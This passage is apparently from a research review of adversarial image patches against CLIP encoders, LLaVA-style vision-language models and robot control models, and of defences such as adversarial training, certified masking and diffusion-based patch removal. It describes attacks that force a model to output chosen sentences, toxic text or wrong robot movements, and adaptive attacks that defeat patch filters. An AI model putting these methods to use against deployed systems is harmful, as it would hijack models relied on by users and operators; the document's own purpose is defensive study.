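The hardened encoders withstood noise six times the strength they were trained to resist, at least when the attacker had not trained on them. The patch seems to have defeated them, with losses for FARE between 88.8% and 99.9% on individual collections. But this patch was unusual and may have been very large.

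The attack chooses the patch's shape as well as its colours. Each pixel has an opacity m between 0 and 1, and the program minimises

similarity + α · Σm + β · roughness

The first term measures the similarity between the encoder's vectors for the altered and original pictures, and the last discourages abrupt changes in the mask and the pattern. Only the penalty α limits the mask's area. With 64 encoders, α was 0.00001, so covering all 50,176 pixels would add only about 0.5 to the objective. Covering the whole picture could easily lower the objective overall, because the similarity starts at 1 and could fall by more than 0.5.

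The penalty α also changed between experiments. With 16 encoders, it was three times its final value, and the patch made ordinary encoders lose 50% of their accuracy. With 32 encoders and twice the final value, they lost 56%. The jump to 96% at the lowest penalty was probably due in large part to a larger patch, since the noise attack, whose limit stayed at 12/255, improved only from 69% to 76%.

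The accuracy figures are also consistent with a patch that hides nearly everything. FARE's 99.9% loss on ImageNet leaves it about as accurate as an encoder that gives every picture the same label. Its lowest loss, 88.8%, was on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. An encoder that gets 90% right there would fall to 10% if it gave every picture the same label, losing 89% of its accuracy.

Huang and colleagues do not report a patch size, and they did not move the patch around. Their result shows that training at 2/255 does not protect CLIP from a patch with no fixed size limit, but it gives little idea of what a patch covering 5% or even 50% of the picture would do. The result for noise with an L2 penalty is more informative, because the hardened encoders lost much less accuracy than the ordinary ones, though they were not fully protected.

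### Causing an error or controlling the answer

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what the attacker knows and wants. Wu and colleagues designed their eyeglasses against the defended model, and any error counted as success. Pintor and colleagues made their patches using other models. These patches caused many errors on hardened networks but almost never produced the chosen label. An attacker who wants to control a model needs it to produce a chosen output, so a defence may stop that attacker even if it leaves the model prone to mistakes.

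Tests on whole vision-language models support this for noise. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) built LLaVA around encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained on very large collections of web pictures. They tried to make the model output three fixed sentences, one containing a web address. The attack had full access to the model and ran for 10,000 steps per picture. With perturbations limited to 8/255, it succeeded in all 75 trials with ordinary CLIP, in 12% with FARE and in none with the largest of the new encoders.

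A harder test allowed changes of up to 128/255 across the whole picture, 32 times the encoders' training budget. Over 1,200 prompts, an attack designed to make the model write toxic text produced 503 toxic answers with ordinary CLIP, 299 with FARE and 137 with the largest new encoder. Changes of this size can reach an L2 distance of 195 from the original picture, while a 160-pixel patch over a mid-grey background can reach only 139. Training against small perturbations can therefore reduce an attacker's influence even when the perturbations are much larger than those used in training.

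This is encouraging for the defence against moving patches, but a patch can change each pixel more than a small perturbation can, and it also hides part of the picture. The toxic answers also did not have to match any particular wording, and the prompts encouraged toxicity.

### How newer encoders are tested

Work in 2026 has made encoders more resistant to noise with less loss of ordinary performance. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared encoders inside LLaVA by a standard caption score. Under their strongest attack at 8/255, the average score was 1.1 with ordinary CLIP, 13.0 with FARE and 41.6 with AdvXLCLIP-L, which was adversarially trained on web pictures and their captions. Without an attack, AdvXLCLIP-L scored 96.1, close to ordinary CLIP's 100.3.

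When the rest of LLaVA was also trained on attacked images, the score under attack rose to 43.5 with AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder. With ordinary CLIP, the score under attack stayed at zero, and the score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8. The language model apparently can't learn to compensate for a fragile encoder.

FARE was less reliable in this study than in the 2025 one, and attacks at 8/255 often made the model produce the attacker's chosen caption. The images were 336 pixels wide instead of 224, so the attacker had 2.25 times as many colour values to adjust, which may explain part of the difference.

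In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the attacked picture's vector close to the original's, much as FARE does, and also match it to a full descriptive caption. Their main results use noise of up to 2/255. The main results of both 2026 studies and of *Robust-LLaVA* use noise across the whole picture, so they do not show how a patch of limited size would affect the newest encoders.

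A direct test would be fairly easy because FARE fits into an existing LLaVA model. Researchers could train a 160-pixel moving patch for each of ordinary CLIP, FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L, then compare how often each patch makes its model produce the target sentence. They would need to use each hardened model's own gradients, since a patch trained on another model could fail for the same reason that Pintor and colleagues' patches did.

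### Do hardened models rely more on visible content?

Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore faint patterns, even useful ones. The model must instead rely on what Ilyas and colleagues call robust features, many of which a person can see. If moving patches fool a model with readable words and objects, this training might leave them effective, or even strengthen them by removing competing evidence.

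A much larger training budget would not solve this problem. An L2 ball of radius 26 contains the 60-pixel patch described earlier, but it also contains pictures in which somebody has painted out a 60-pixel object that differs from its background by 0.25. A model that gave the same answer everywhere in the ball would have to ignore whether the object was there. In Wu and colleagues' tests, large budgets already reduced accuracy on unattacked images. Their road-sign classifier trained against perturbations of up to 32/255 got only 66% of these images right, compared with 99% after normal training.

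Some evidence suggests that hardened encoders are less accurate than ordinary ones on images containing misleading words. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested FARE and TeCoA on photographs of objects with misleading written labels. Accuracy was 31.6%, lower than for ordinary CLIP. But the hardened encoders also did worse on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult, unaltered photographs, where they got 34.2% right. A general loss of ability could therefore explain both results, even if the encoders are not especially sensitive to text.

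Results from an attack on whole models suggest the opposite. In *Robust-LLaVA*'s tests, harmful text written into pictures succeeded 62% of the time with ordinary CLIP, 56% with FARE and 48% with the largest new encoder. But the hardened models may simply have been worse at reading the text, and so less likely to follow it. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on questions about text in ordinary pictures fell from 44% with CLIP to 33% with FARE and 24% with the new encoder.

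Visible structure alone, however, does not enable an attack to defeat hardened models. Huang and colleagues noticed building-like shapes and nonsense lettering in their faint noise, even though they had not trained it at random positions. As they used more encoders, the shapes became clearer and the attack became more successful on ordinary CLIP, but FARE and TeCoA still resisted most of it. The shapes people saw were also a poor guide to the noise's effect, since CLIP often labelled the altered pictures as cheese dishes or, among road signs, as an ice warning.

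The newest encoders could help show whether a model really resists patches that contain words or just reads poorly. In Malik and colleagues' 2026 tests, a larger version of AdvXLCLIP correctly answered 42.3% of questions about text in pictures, almost as many as ordinary CLIP (42.9%). If it also resisted moving patches that contain words, poor reading could not be the reason.

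## Can a model be trained or proved to withstand patches?

Adversarial training can use pictures that contain patches instead of faint noise, and certification can prove that no patch up to a certain size will change a model's answer. Training on patches has worked far better against them than training on noise, although most tests used patches similar in size to those used in training. Proofs cover patches with any content, but so far only small ones.

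### Training on the worst rectangle

With patches, the inner maximum of adversarial training runs over positions as well as colours:

θ\* = argmin E[ max over p and ℓ of L( f(A(p, x, ℓ); θ), y ) ]

Optimising a patch's colours at every position would take too long, so Wu and colleagues choose the position first. Their program slides a plain grey rectangle over the picture to find where the rectangle raises the loss most, then optimises the colours there with up to 50 gradient steps. On face pictures it tries only every fifth pixel in each direction, or about one position in 25. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist 30 positions before it tries the rectangle. Any wrong label counts as a success for the attack, so the training does not prepare the model for only one target label.

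Face classifiers were trained on rectangles of 100 by 50 pixels or on 70-pixel squares, each covering about 10% of the picture. The table shows how often each classifier was still right when attacked with the randomly placed patches that had defeated the defences against faint noise.

| Patch area | No defence | Trained on rectangles | Trained on squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 99% | 99% | 99% |
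| 5% | 81% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 41% | 98% | 97% |
| 15% | 19% | 97% | 97% |
| 20% | 10% | 81% | 63% |
| 25% | 6% | 24% | 44% |

The protection extended to patches with 1.5 times the area used in training, then dropped quickly and became erratic. At 20%, the classifiers trained with the faster search scored 57% and 92%, so small differences in training had a large effect outside the range of patch sizes used in training.

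Training on one solid rectangle also helped against attacks of other shapes. A road-sign classifier trained on 7-pixel squares recognised 90.5% of stop signs after 1,000 steps of the sticker attack, compared with 25% for the undefended classifier, even though the attack used several small stickers. Its ordinary accuracy across all the road signs fell from 98.7% to 92.5%.

### Searching for the worst position

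Wu and colleagues tested square patches that had to work on many pictures. A patch made for a single picture is usually stronger, and *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) used such patches for both training and testing. After each change to the colours, the program tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the move that raises the loss most.

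The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a collection of German road signs, both with pictures 32 pixels wide. Each patch was 8 pixels wide, covering 6% of the picture, and stayed out of the central 10-by-10 square to avoid hiding the object. The table gives accuracy when the attacker has 33 attempts at each picture and needs only one to succeed.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, fixed place | CIFAR-10, random place | CIFAR-10, searched place | Signs, fixed place | Signs, random place | Signs, searched place |
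|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| Random colours, random place | 5.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 93.3% | 30.8% | 20.1% |
| Optimised, fixed place | 36.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% | 97.0% | 14.4% | 6.1% |
| Optimised, random place | 49.0% | 39.1% | 36.7% | 96.6% | 88.7% | 83.6% |
| Optimised, searched place | 72.1% | 60.4% | 54.9% | 96.7% | 92.6% | 89.4% |

A defence trained on patches in one place fails when the patch moves, much as a patch made for one place stops working when it is moved. On road signs, accuracy fell from 97% to 14%, lower than after training on squares of random colours. Training on patches in random places also protected against patches in a fixed place.

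Computing time is sometimes better used for longer training attacks than for finding the worst patch position. When Rao and colleagues raised the number of colour steps per training attack from 25 to 50 and left the position random, CIFAR-10 accuracy against searched patches reached 64%, higher than when they trained with the position search. On road signs, the longer attack brought no such gain.

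Measured robustness depends just as much on the strength of the attack used to test it. The CIFAR-10 model trained on random positions got 83% of pictures right when the attacker took 50 steps, but 43% when the attacker took 1,000. Wu and colleagues' patch attack took only 100 steps per picture, so a longer attack might have lowered their figures too.

Robustness to patches made for single pictures carried over to a universal patch. This patch raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 model's error rate to 74.8%, but the model trained on patches at searched positions had an error rate of only 9.1%, close to its 8.8% without a patch.

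### A library of patches

Moving patches that work on any picture are harder to train against directly, because making one takes thousands of steps and the best patch changes whenever the model does. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) addresses this by keeping a library of 1,000 patches and improving them alongside the model. Each patch has its own target label, so that the patches do not all exploit the same weakness.

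At every training step, the program draws five patches from the library, places them at random and picks the one that harms the model most. It refines this patch with five gradient steps on the current picture and trains the model on the result. It then moves the stored patch Ξ a quarter of the way towards the refined version ξ:

Ξ ← 0.75 · Ξ + 0.25 · ξ

The stored patch thus accumulates what works across many pictures and positions, and a few steps are enough to bring it up to date.

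The tests used pictures 64 pixels wide in 200 classes, with 24-pixel patches covering 14% of the picture at random positions. Metzen and colleagues started the attacker's optimisation from either random noise or part of a photograph, and in another version they limited the patch to coarse patterns. The last column also accounts for attacks that reused patches from earlier in training.

| Training | No patch | Attack from noise | Attack from a photograph | Coarse patterns only | Worst attack |
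|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| One patch, updated throughout | 49% | 41% | 9% | 15% | 9% |
| Library that starts as noise | 58% | 56% | 32% | 26% | 23% |
| Library that starts as photographs | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% | 53% |

The third and fourth rows are directly relevant to patches that show words and objects. Both models resisted patches that began as noise, but the model trained on a noise-based library was much more vulnerable to patches that began as photographs or had only coarse patterns. A defender who trains a model only on texture-like patches may therefore overestimate how well it resists picture-like ones.

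Once the library itself began with photographs, recognisable content gave the attacker no obvious advantage. Against the weaker models, the strongest patches often looked like their target, such as a police van, a ladybird or an orange. These patches did not fool the best model, and the strongest patches made for it showed nothing recognisable. A gradient-free attack reduced that model's accuracy only to 57%, so its robustness did not come from hiding the gradient.

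The library method beat the alternatives at every patch size below 40 pixels, or 39% of the picture. That is the widest range in any of these training studies, but the patch that controlled LLaVA was larger, covering half the image. Training took about two days, compared with 11 hours for ordinary training.

Neither Metzen and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues found that training on patches reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. But when Metzen and colleagues applied their method to universal noise of up to 20/255, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 55% to 48%. Rao and colleagues suggest that pictures with patches differ so much from ordinary ones that learning to handle them does not interfere with the rest of what the model has learned.

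### Patches that show objects

Casper and colleagues tested adversarial training on a small scale against the attacks they had made with an image generator. They chose five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers, and made 1,024 pictures for each pair, half of them attacked. They trained the network to choose between the two classes in each pair. They did this separately for three forms of attack: patches, changes to one region of a generated image, and changes to its overall texture. Accuracy rose by 42 percentage points on average and by 60 for patches.

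The result shows that a network can learn to ignore recognisable patches, at least in a very easy task. For one pair, accuracy rose by 69 points, so it must have started at 31% or less, which is worse than guessing. The patches had therefore been leading the network to choose the wrong class. Casper and colleagues did not test whether training on one form of attack protected against another, and they describe no new attack on the retrained networks.

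### Hardening a robot's vision encoder

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether protection extends from one attack to others in a much larger model. Their Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) needs only the parameters of a robot model's encoders. It looks for a patch that changes the vectors of the picture's grid squares as much as possible and also disturbs their relation to the instruction. To measure that disturbance, it averages

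| cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(pᵢ′, wⱼ) |

over all squares i and instruction tokens j. Here pᵢ and pᵢ′ are a square's vectors without and with the patch, wⱼ is a token's vector, and cos is the cosine similarity.

To defend the robot, they fine-tune its vision encoder F so that a patched picture gives nearly the same vectors as the clean picture gave in the original encoder F₀:

minimise ½ ‖F(x) − F₀(x)‖² + ½ ‖F(x with patch) − F₀(x)‖²

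The first term keeps the encoder accurate on clean pictures, and the second is the FARE objective with a patch in place of faint noise. The program keeps optimising the patch during fine-tuning and starts a new one every 1,000 steps. The rest of the robot model stays the same.

The table shows how often OpenVLA failed, averaged over four groups of simulated tasks. Each patch covered 5% of the picture. The last two patches come from an earlier study and directly target the robot's movements.

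| Patch | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 27% |
| Random noise | 47% | 27% |
| EDPA | 100% | 66% |
| Patch that changes the direction of movement | 97% | 61% |
| Patch that makes commands as wrong as possible | 97% | 78% |

The fine-tuning removed almost all the harm that a random patch caused by covering part of the view. It also helped against two attacks that were not part of the training, though much less against one of them. EDPA patches, like the earlier patches against robot models, contain shapes that resemble a robot arm, so the encoder learned some resistance to recognisable content.

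The protection was far from complete. With EDPA, the robot still failed between 39% and 91% of the time across the four groups of tasks, and most often on the longest tasks. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they optimised new patches against the hardened encoder. Reusing patches optimised against the original encoder would make the defence look stronger than it is. They also did not test the defence on patches of other sizes.

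### Proof by interval bounds

A model trained to withstand patches may do well in tests and still fail against a better attack. A certified defence rules this out for all patches up to a stated size. Chiang and colleagues presented the first certified defence against patches, which tracks the range of values that a patch could produce in each layer of the network.

Suppose that the patch's position is known. Each colour value under the patch can be anything from 0 to 1, and every other value is fixed. If a unit in the first layer computes 0.5a − 0.8b + 0.3c, and the patch covers a and b but not c, which is 0.9, the result must lie between −0.53 and 0.77. Many networks then replace negative values with zero, which leaves a range of 0 to 0.77. For a whole layer with weights W and constants b, the new limits are

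W · (upper + lower)/2 + b ± |W| · (upper − lower)/2

where "upper" and "lower" are the limits from the layer before, and |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The program repeats this through all the layers. If the lowest possible score for the right label is still above the highest possible score for every other label, no colours at that position can change the answer. The program then repeats the check for every position, which means 784 times for a 5-pixel patch in a 32-pixel picture.

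The ranges are usually too wide because the method treats each unit's worst case as independent. If two units always have the same value and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is 0, but the method allows anything from −0.77 to 0.77. Ordinary networks therefore rarely pass, so Chiang and colleagues train theirs to keep the ranges narrow. Checking all positions at every training step is slow, and they found it more efficient to train a larger network on a few random positions. They still check every position for the final proof.

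A proof for a square patch also covers any smaller shape that fits inside the square. Long thin patches do not fit, so Chiang and colleagues checked them separately. With patches of about 25 pixels on CIFAR-10, they could prove that the model would answer correctly for 30.3% of pictures when the patch was square, and for 25.1% to 30.7% when it had one of the other shapes. They doubted that the method would work on pictures as large as ImageNet's.

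### Counting the votes a patch can touch

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, use a simpler method to prove robustness. They show the classifier one narrow vertical band of the picture at a time, with everything else blank, and count its prediction for each band as a vote. A patch can affect only the votes from bands that overlap it.

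If the picture is w pixels wide, there are w possible bands, since a band that runs off one edge continues at the other. A patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 bands of width s. Each touched band can switch from the leading label to its closest rival, which reduces the lead by two votes. The answer is therefore safe if

votes for the leader − votes for the closest rival ≥ 2 · (m + s − 1)

with one extra vote needed if ties go to the rival.

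In a picture 32 pixels wide, with bands 4 pixels wide, a 5-pixel patch touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands, so it can change at most 8 votes. If 25 bands vote "cat" and 7 vote "dog", "cat" still wins by at least 17 to 15, which proves that the answer withstands the patch. If the vote is 23 to 9, the patch could change it to 15 to 17, so there is no proof.

The method resembles the randomised smoothing used against faint noise, but it doesn't rely on random sampling. An earlier defence let the classifier see a random selection of separate pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 of the 784 pixels in a small picture of a handwritten digit, so that defence could only estimate the vote from a sample. There are few enough bands that the program can count every vote.

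Keeping the visible pixels together also makes them less likely to overlap the patch. In an 8-by-8 picture with a 3-by-3 patch, four separate random pixels include at least one from the patch 46% of the time, whereas a 2-by-2 block overlaps it in 16 of 64 positions, or 25%. In Levine and Feizi's tests, bands worked better than blocks.

### Two rounds of masking

A narrow band often contains too little of an object to recognise it. PatchCleanser, a defence that Chong Xiang and colleagues at Princeton University published in 2022, instead hides only a small part of the picture at a time. It can use any image classifier.

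The defender first chooses the largest patch to guard against, then a set of masks so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it lies. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel picture, 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide, are enough.

In the first round, the program applies each mask on its own and classifies the 36 results. If all 36 labels match, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each picture with a minority label and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If a picture keeps its minority label under every second mask, the program returns that label. If none does, it returns the majority label.

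The proof needs one condition: the classifier must give the right label for the clean picture under every possible pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs. Now suppose that an attacker adds a patch:

- One of the first-round masks hides the patch completely. That picture is the same as the clean picture with the mask, so its label is right. If all the first-round labels agree, they must therefore all be right.
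- A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch. The result is the clean picture under two masks, whose label is right, so the labels no longer agree.
- If the majority label is wrong, the right label is in the minority. The picture whose first mask hid the patch keeps the right label under every second mask, so the program accepts it.

PatchGuard, an earlier defence from the same group, instead limits a patch's effect within the network. Each unit takes input from only a small area of the picture, so a patch can corrupt only a few units. The program then ignores the area with suspiciously strong evidence for a label.

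The table compares certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly and for which the proof holds.

| Method | Pictures | Patch width | Share of picture | Accuracy, no patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | CIFAR-10 | 2 pixels | 0.4% | 65.8% | 51.9% |
| Interval bounds | CIFAR-10 | 5 pixels | 2.4% | 47.8% | 30.3% |
| Votes by bands | CIFAR-10 | 5 pixels | 2.4% | 83.8% | 57.6% |
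| Votes by bands | ImageNet | 42 pixels | 2–4% | 44.6% | 13.9% |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 32 pixels | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |

Most of the progress between 2020 and 2022 came from methods that let the classifier use more of the picture. Interval bounds still did better than votes by bands against 5-pixel patches on handwritten digits, with 60.4% against 52.4%.

### Checking a network by semidefinite programming

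These defences change how a classifier is trained or used. Nakagawa and colleagues instead propose a way to check a network without changing it or testing each patch position separately. They divide the picture into m fixed blocks and assume an attacker can change at most k of them, each by an L2 distance of up to ε. They then check whether any such change can raise a wrong label's score above the right one's.

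An exact answer requires a yes-or-no variable for every block and every unit in the network, and solving for them all takes too long except in small networks. Nakagawa and colleagues make the problem easier in two steps, neither of which takes any freedom away from the attacker and both of which can add some. A network that passes the easier test would therefore also pass the exact one, but a failure is inconclusive.

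In the first step, they collect the values of all units in a vector v and rewrite the problem in terms of the matrix P = vvᵀ, which contains the products of every pair of values. They then drop the requirement that P come from a single vector. The result is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices that general methods can solve efficiently.

The second step removes the choice of blocks. In place of "at most k blocks, each by at most ε", the attacker must satisfy

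‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δₘ‖ ≤ k · ε

where δ₁ to δₘ are the changes to the blocks. This condition, called Group-Lasso, discourages spreading the change over the picture. If k = 1, ε = 2 and there are 16 blocks, an attacker who treats all blocks equally can change each by only 0.125. An ordinary L2 limit of 2 on the whole picture would allow 0.5 per block.

The Group-Lasso version took less than 3% of the computing time of the version that still chose blocks, and its result differed by 0.34% on average. On images of digits, it verified 91% of cases for an adversarially trained network, while earlier methods verified at most 70%.

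That 91% is not comparable with the certified accuracies above. The blocks have fixed borders, so a patch across the corner where four blocks meet counts as four changed blocks. The limit ε also restricts the patch's colours. To allow any content in a block of 16 greyscale pixels, ε would have to be 4, the square root of 16. The proof covers a freely coloured patch in every position only if k and ε are large enough.

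### What the patch contains does not matter

The proofs for interval bounds, votes by bands and PatchCleanser do not depend on what the patch shows. A patch that touches eight votes can change at most those eight, whether it shows meaningless texture, a stop sign or the word "malware". The proofs also cover every position, so they already hold for a moving patch. Defences that rely on the patch being fragile or looking unnatural have neither advantage.

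The certificate also applies to a picture that may already contain a patch. If the lead in the vote is large enough in that picture, removing a patch of the stated size could not change the answer. The user then knows that no such patch determined the answer, but not whether the answer is right.

However, the defender has to choose the maximum patch size in advance, and the usual proofs assume a single patch. A web page with several advertisements from the same attacker would need a proof that covers several patches at once.

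### Why the proofs stop at small patches

The patch that made LLaVA write a chosen sentence was 160 pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture. Voting by bands cannot certify an answer against a patch that large, however good the classifier is. Even with bands one pixel wide, the patch touches 160 of the 224 bands, so the leading answer would need to be ahead by 320 votes when there are only 224. Voting by square blocks fails for the same reason, since the patch touches at least 25,600 of the 50,176 blocks and the necessary lead would be at least 51,200 votes.

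PatchCleanser has no such fixed limit, but its condition becomes unrealistic because the classifier would have to recognise the object from two corners of the picture. The masks must be at least 160 pixels wide, so two of them in opposite corners leave only two 64-pixel squares visible, or 16% of the picture.

If a patch can hide everything that distinguishes a cat from a dog, no method can guarantee the right answer for every position of the patch. Certificates are therefore most useful against patches much smaller than the object. Even the stationary patches that controlled LLaVA, which covered about 7% of the picture, were larger than the ImageNet patches in the table.

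### From labels to sentences

All of these proofs apply to models that choose from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model has no such list, and it can give equally good but differently worded answers to two masked versions of a picture. Sun and colleagues' SmoothVLM takes a vote among a vision-language model's answers, but its formula depends on how fragile the patch is, so it does not cover all patches.

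A proof for generated text is possible in principle if the model chooses every token by a vote over the same partial views. If the first token wins by a larger margin than a patch can overturn, the patch cannot change it. The untouched views then continue from identical text, so the same argument applies to each later token.

A single close vote breaks the proof for the rest of the answer, and in ordinary writing several next words are often about equally likely. If each token passed independently with a probability of 95%, a 50-token answer would pass only 8% of the time. The method might work better when the request has little to do with the picture, such as a request for a recipe, because hiding parts of the picture should then hardly affect the answer. Screenshots would be harder, because an agent that has to click a particular button needs to see it, and some of the masks or bands would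 hide it.

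## Can a patch be found and removed before it acts?

A defender can try to find the patch, remove it and give the rest of the picture to an ordinary model, instead of making the model itself withstand the patch. The model usually needs no retraining, and the defender often does not have to set a maximum patch size in advance. But the defender has to distinguish the patch from everything else in the picture, and then decide what to put in its place.

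### Two early filters

Digital Watermarking, a defence Jamie Hayes published in 2018, looks for patches using the classifier's gradient. Small changes to the pixels in and around an optimised patch tend to affect the loss strongly, so the defence masks pixels wherever large gradients are unusually densely clustered.

Local Gradient Smoothing, by Muzammal Naseer and colleagues (2019), looks only at the picture. Colours in an optimised patch usually change sharply from one pixel to the next, so the program darkens each pixel in proportion to the sharpness of the change there:

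x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − λ · g(x))

Here g(x) is the local rate of change, with small values set to zero, and λ controls the strength of the filter.

Both filters worked fairly well against attackers who ignored them. Chiang and colleagues then trained patches with the filters in place. They could calculate gradients directly through the multiplication in Local Gradient Smoothing. Digital Watermarking has no useful gradient, so they used Athalye and colleagues' shortcut of calculating gradients as if the filter changed nothing. The table shows the defended classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet pictures with a patch in a corner.

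| Patch width | Smoothing, ordinary attack | Smoothing, adaptive attack | Watermarking, ordinary attack | Watermarking, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 pixels | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 pixels | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 pixels | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers can also get round Local Gradient Smoothing by adding a penalty on sharp colour changes when they train the patch.

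### Finding a patch by reconstructing the picture

DiffPure's noise either leaves a patch in place or destroys the rest of the picture. DIFFender, the defence that Wei and colleagues extended, uses this failure. At a middle noise level (t\* = 0.5), the diffusion model's reconstructions match across most of the picture but differ at the patch, which the model has difficulty reconstructing.

The program adds noise to the picture and reconstructs it twice, each time in a single step, using a text prompt such as "adversarial" for one reconstruction and an empty prompt for the other. It repeats this three times, averages the differences between the two reconstructions and marks every place where the average exceeds a threshold. It then smooths and slightly widens the marked region and repaints it with a full run of the diffusion model. Wei and colleagues improved the prompts by replacing their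 words with vectors tuned on eight attacked pictures.

They compared DIFFender with two other defences. SAC uses a network trained to mark patches pixel by pixel, and Jedi looks for regions of high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict. The table shows the accuracy of Inception v3 on pictures that it labels correctly without a patch.

| Patch area | No defence | SAC | Jedi | DIFFender |
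|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64.3% | 81.8% | 61.7% | 86.1% |
| 1% | 50.8% | 83.8% | 56.4% | 87.3% |
| 5% | 0% | 84.2% | 67.6% | 88.3% |
| 10% | 0% | 60.9% | 42.2% | 70.5% |
| 15% | 0% | 34.8% | 33.8% | 56.6% |

All three defences become much less effective against patches larger than 5%. Wei and colleagues tuned the prompts only on 5% patches, which may explain part of DIFFender's decline, but larger patches also hide more of the object.

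DiffPAD, by Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DiffPAD*, needs only one reconstruction to find the patch. It shrinks the picture, which damages the patch's fine pattern, then uses a diffusion model to restore the full resolution. The patch usually changes more than its surroundings. To decide how large a change counts, the program sets the threshold

τ = μ · E + ν

where E is the mean squared difference between the original and restored pictures, and μ and ν are constants. The formula reflects a proof that an upper limit on the total difference grows linearly with the patch's area. The number of pixels above the threshold gives an estimate of this area. The program then slides a square window of that size over the picture, picks the position with the most changed pixels and repaints it. This works only if there is a single patch that fits in a square.

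In tests with adaptive attacks, Inception v3 kept 90.0% accuracy against Brown and colleagues' patch and 88.3% against LaVAN. DIFFender scored 88.3% and 71.9%, but Fu and colleagues copied these figures from the earlier study instead of rerunning the attacks.

These attacks may have been too weak to show how robust DIFFender and DiffPAD are. Both teams gave the adaptive attacker only 100 steps, though Fu and colleagues allowed 500 when the attacker did not know about the defence. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Local Gradient Smoothing kept 55.5% accuracy against an adaptive 5% patch, but Chiang and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to 3% on the same classifier with a patch covering about 4% of the picture. Diffusion models use random noise, which makes them harder to attack than a fixed filter, so a stronger attack might do less damage to DIFFender or DiffPAD than it did to Local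 Gradient Smoothing.

### What SmoothVLM's guarantee assumes

SmoothVLM blacks out random pixels in copies of a picture and takes a vote among the copies, so it does not have to find the patch. Sun and colleagues also tried swapping the pixels' colour channels and giving the pixels random colours, but blacking them out worked most reliably.

The guarantee for the vote depends on how likely a single masked copy is to defeat the attack. Sun and colleagues call a patch "q-unstable" if altering at least a fraction q of its pixels makes the attack fail with a probability of at least 1 − ε. They subtract a further allowance μ because the program also masks pixels outside the patch. If the program blacks out each pixel with probability p, the chance α that a single copy defeats the attack satisfies

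α ≥ (1 − ε − μ) · P(at least a fraction q of the patch's pixels are black)

For a 60-by-60-pixel patch and p = 20%, the program blacks out about 720 of the 3,600 pixels, rarely more than 75 above or below that number. If q is 15%, the patch fails once 540 pixels are black, which will almost certainly happen; if q is 25%, the threshold is 900, which will almost never be reached. So the last factor is nearly always close to 1 or 0, depending on how fragile the patch is.

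The vote also depends on knowing the attacker's target text, which a real defender would not have. A second language model judges whether each answer means the same as this text, which Sun and colleagues knew because they had made the attacks. A real defender would have to compare the answers with one another or look for general signs of manipulation.

### Suppressing a patch inside a robot model

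In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) look for traces of the patch in the robot model's internal activity, without altering the image. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each internal vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set (12 at a time for the robot model π0.5). They switched a patch on and off while the robot worked, and chose the direction whose strength changed most consistently with the patch.

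A separate linear classifier, called a probe, estimates whether a patch is present. For π0.5, it reads the vectors in the fifth layer of the language model, after the vision encoder has processed the picture. When the probe detects a patch, the program changes each vector h in a later layer to

h − λ · z · d

where d is the chosen direction, z its strength in the current picture, and λ the share to remove, usually 0.2 or 0.3.

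The probe found the patch in 82% to 85% of the frames that contained it and raised false alarms in less than 1% of the others. The table shows how often two robot models completed their tasks. A "burst" is ten consecutive frames with the patch visible. The gripper picture is an ordinary, unoptimised image of a robot gripper.

| Situation | π0.5, no defence | π0.5, defence | SmolVLA, no defence | SmolVLA, defence |
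|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 54.4% | 54.6% | 41.4% | 36.6% |
| Optimised patch, 3 bursts | 46.8% | 49.2% | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Optimised patch, 10 bursts | 26.0% | 32.4% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| Optimised patch, always visible | 12.4% | 9.0% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Gripper picture, 3 bursts | 30.4% | 46.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gripper picture, 10 bursts | 4.4% | 33.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

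Against the optimised patch, only the gain from 26.0% to 32.4% is hard to attribute to chance. Each figure is based on 500 attempts. The defence did not help when the patch stayed in view, as a sticker on a workbench would. Better detection would not solve this, because even when the frames containing the patch were identified perfectly, π0.5 completed only 7.4% of its tasks with the patch always visible.

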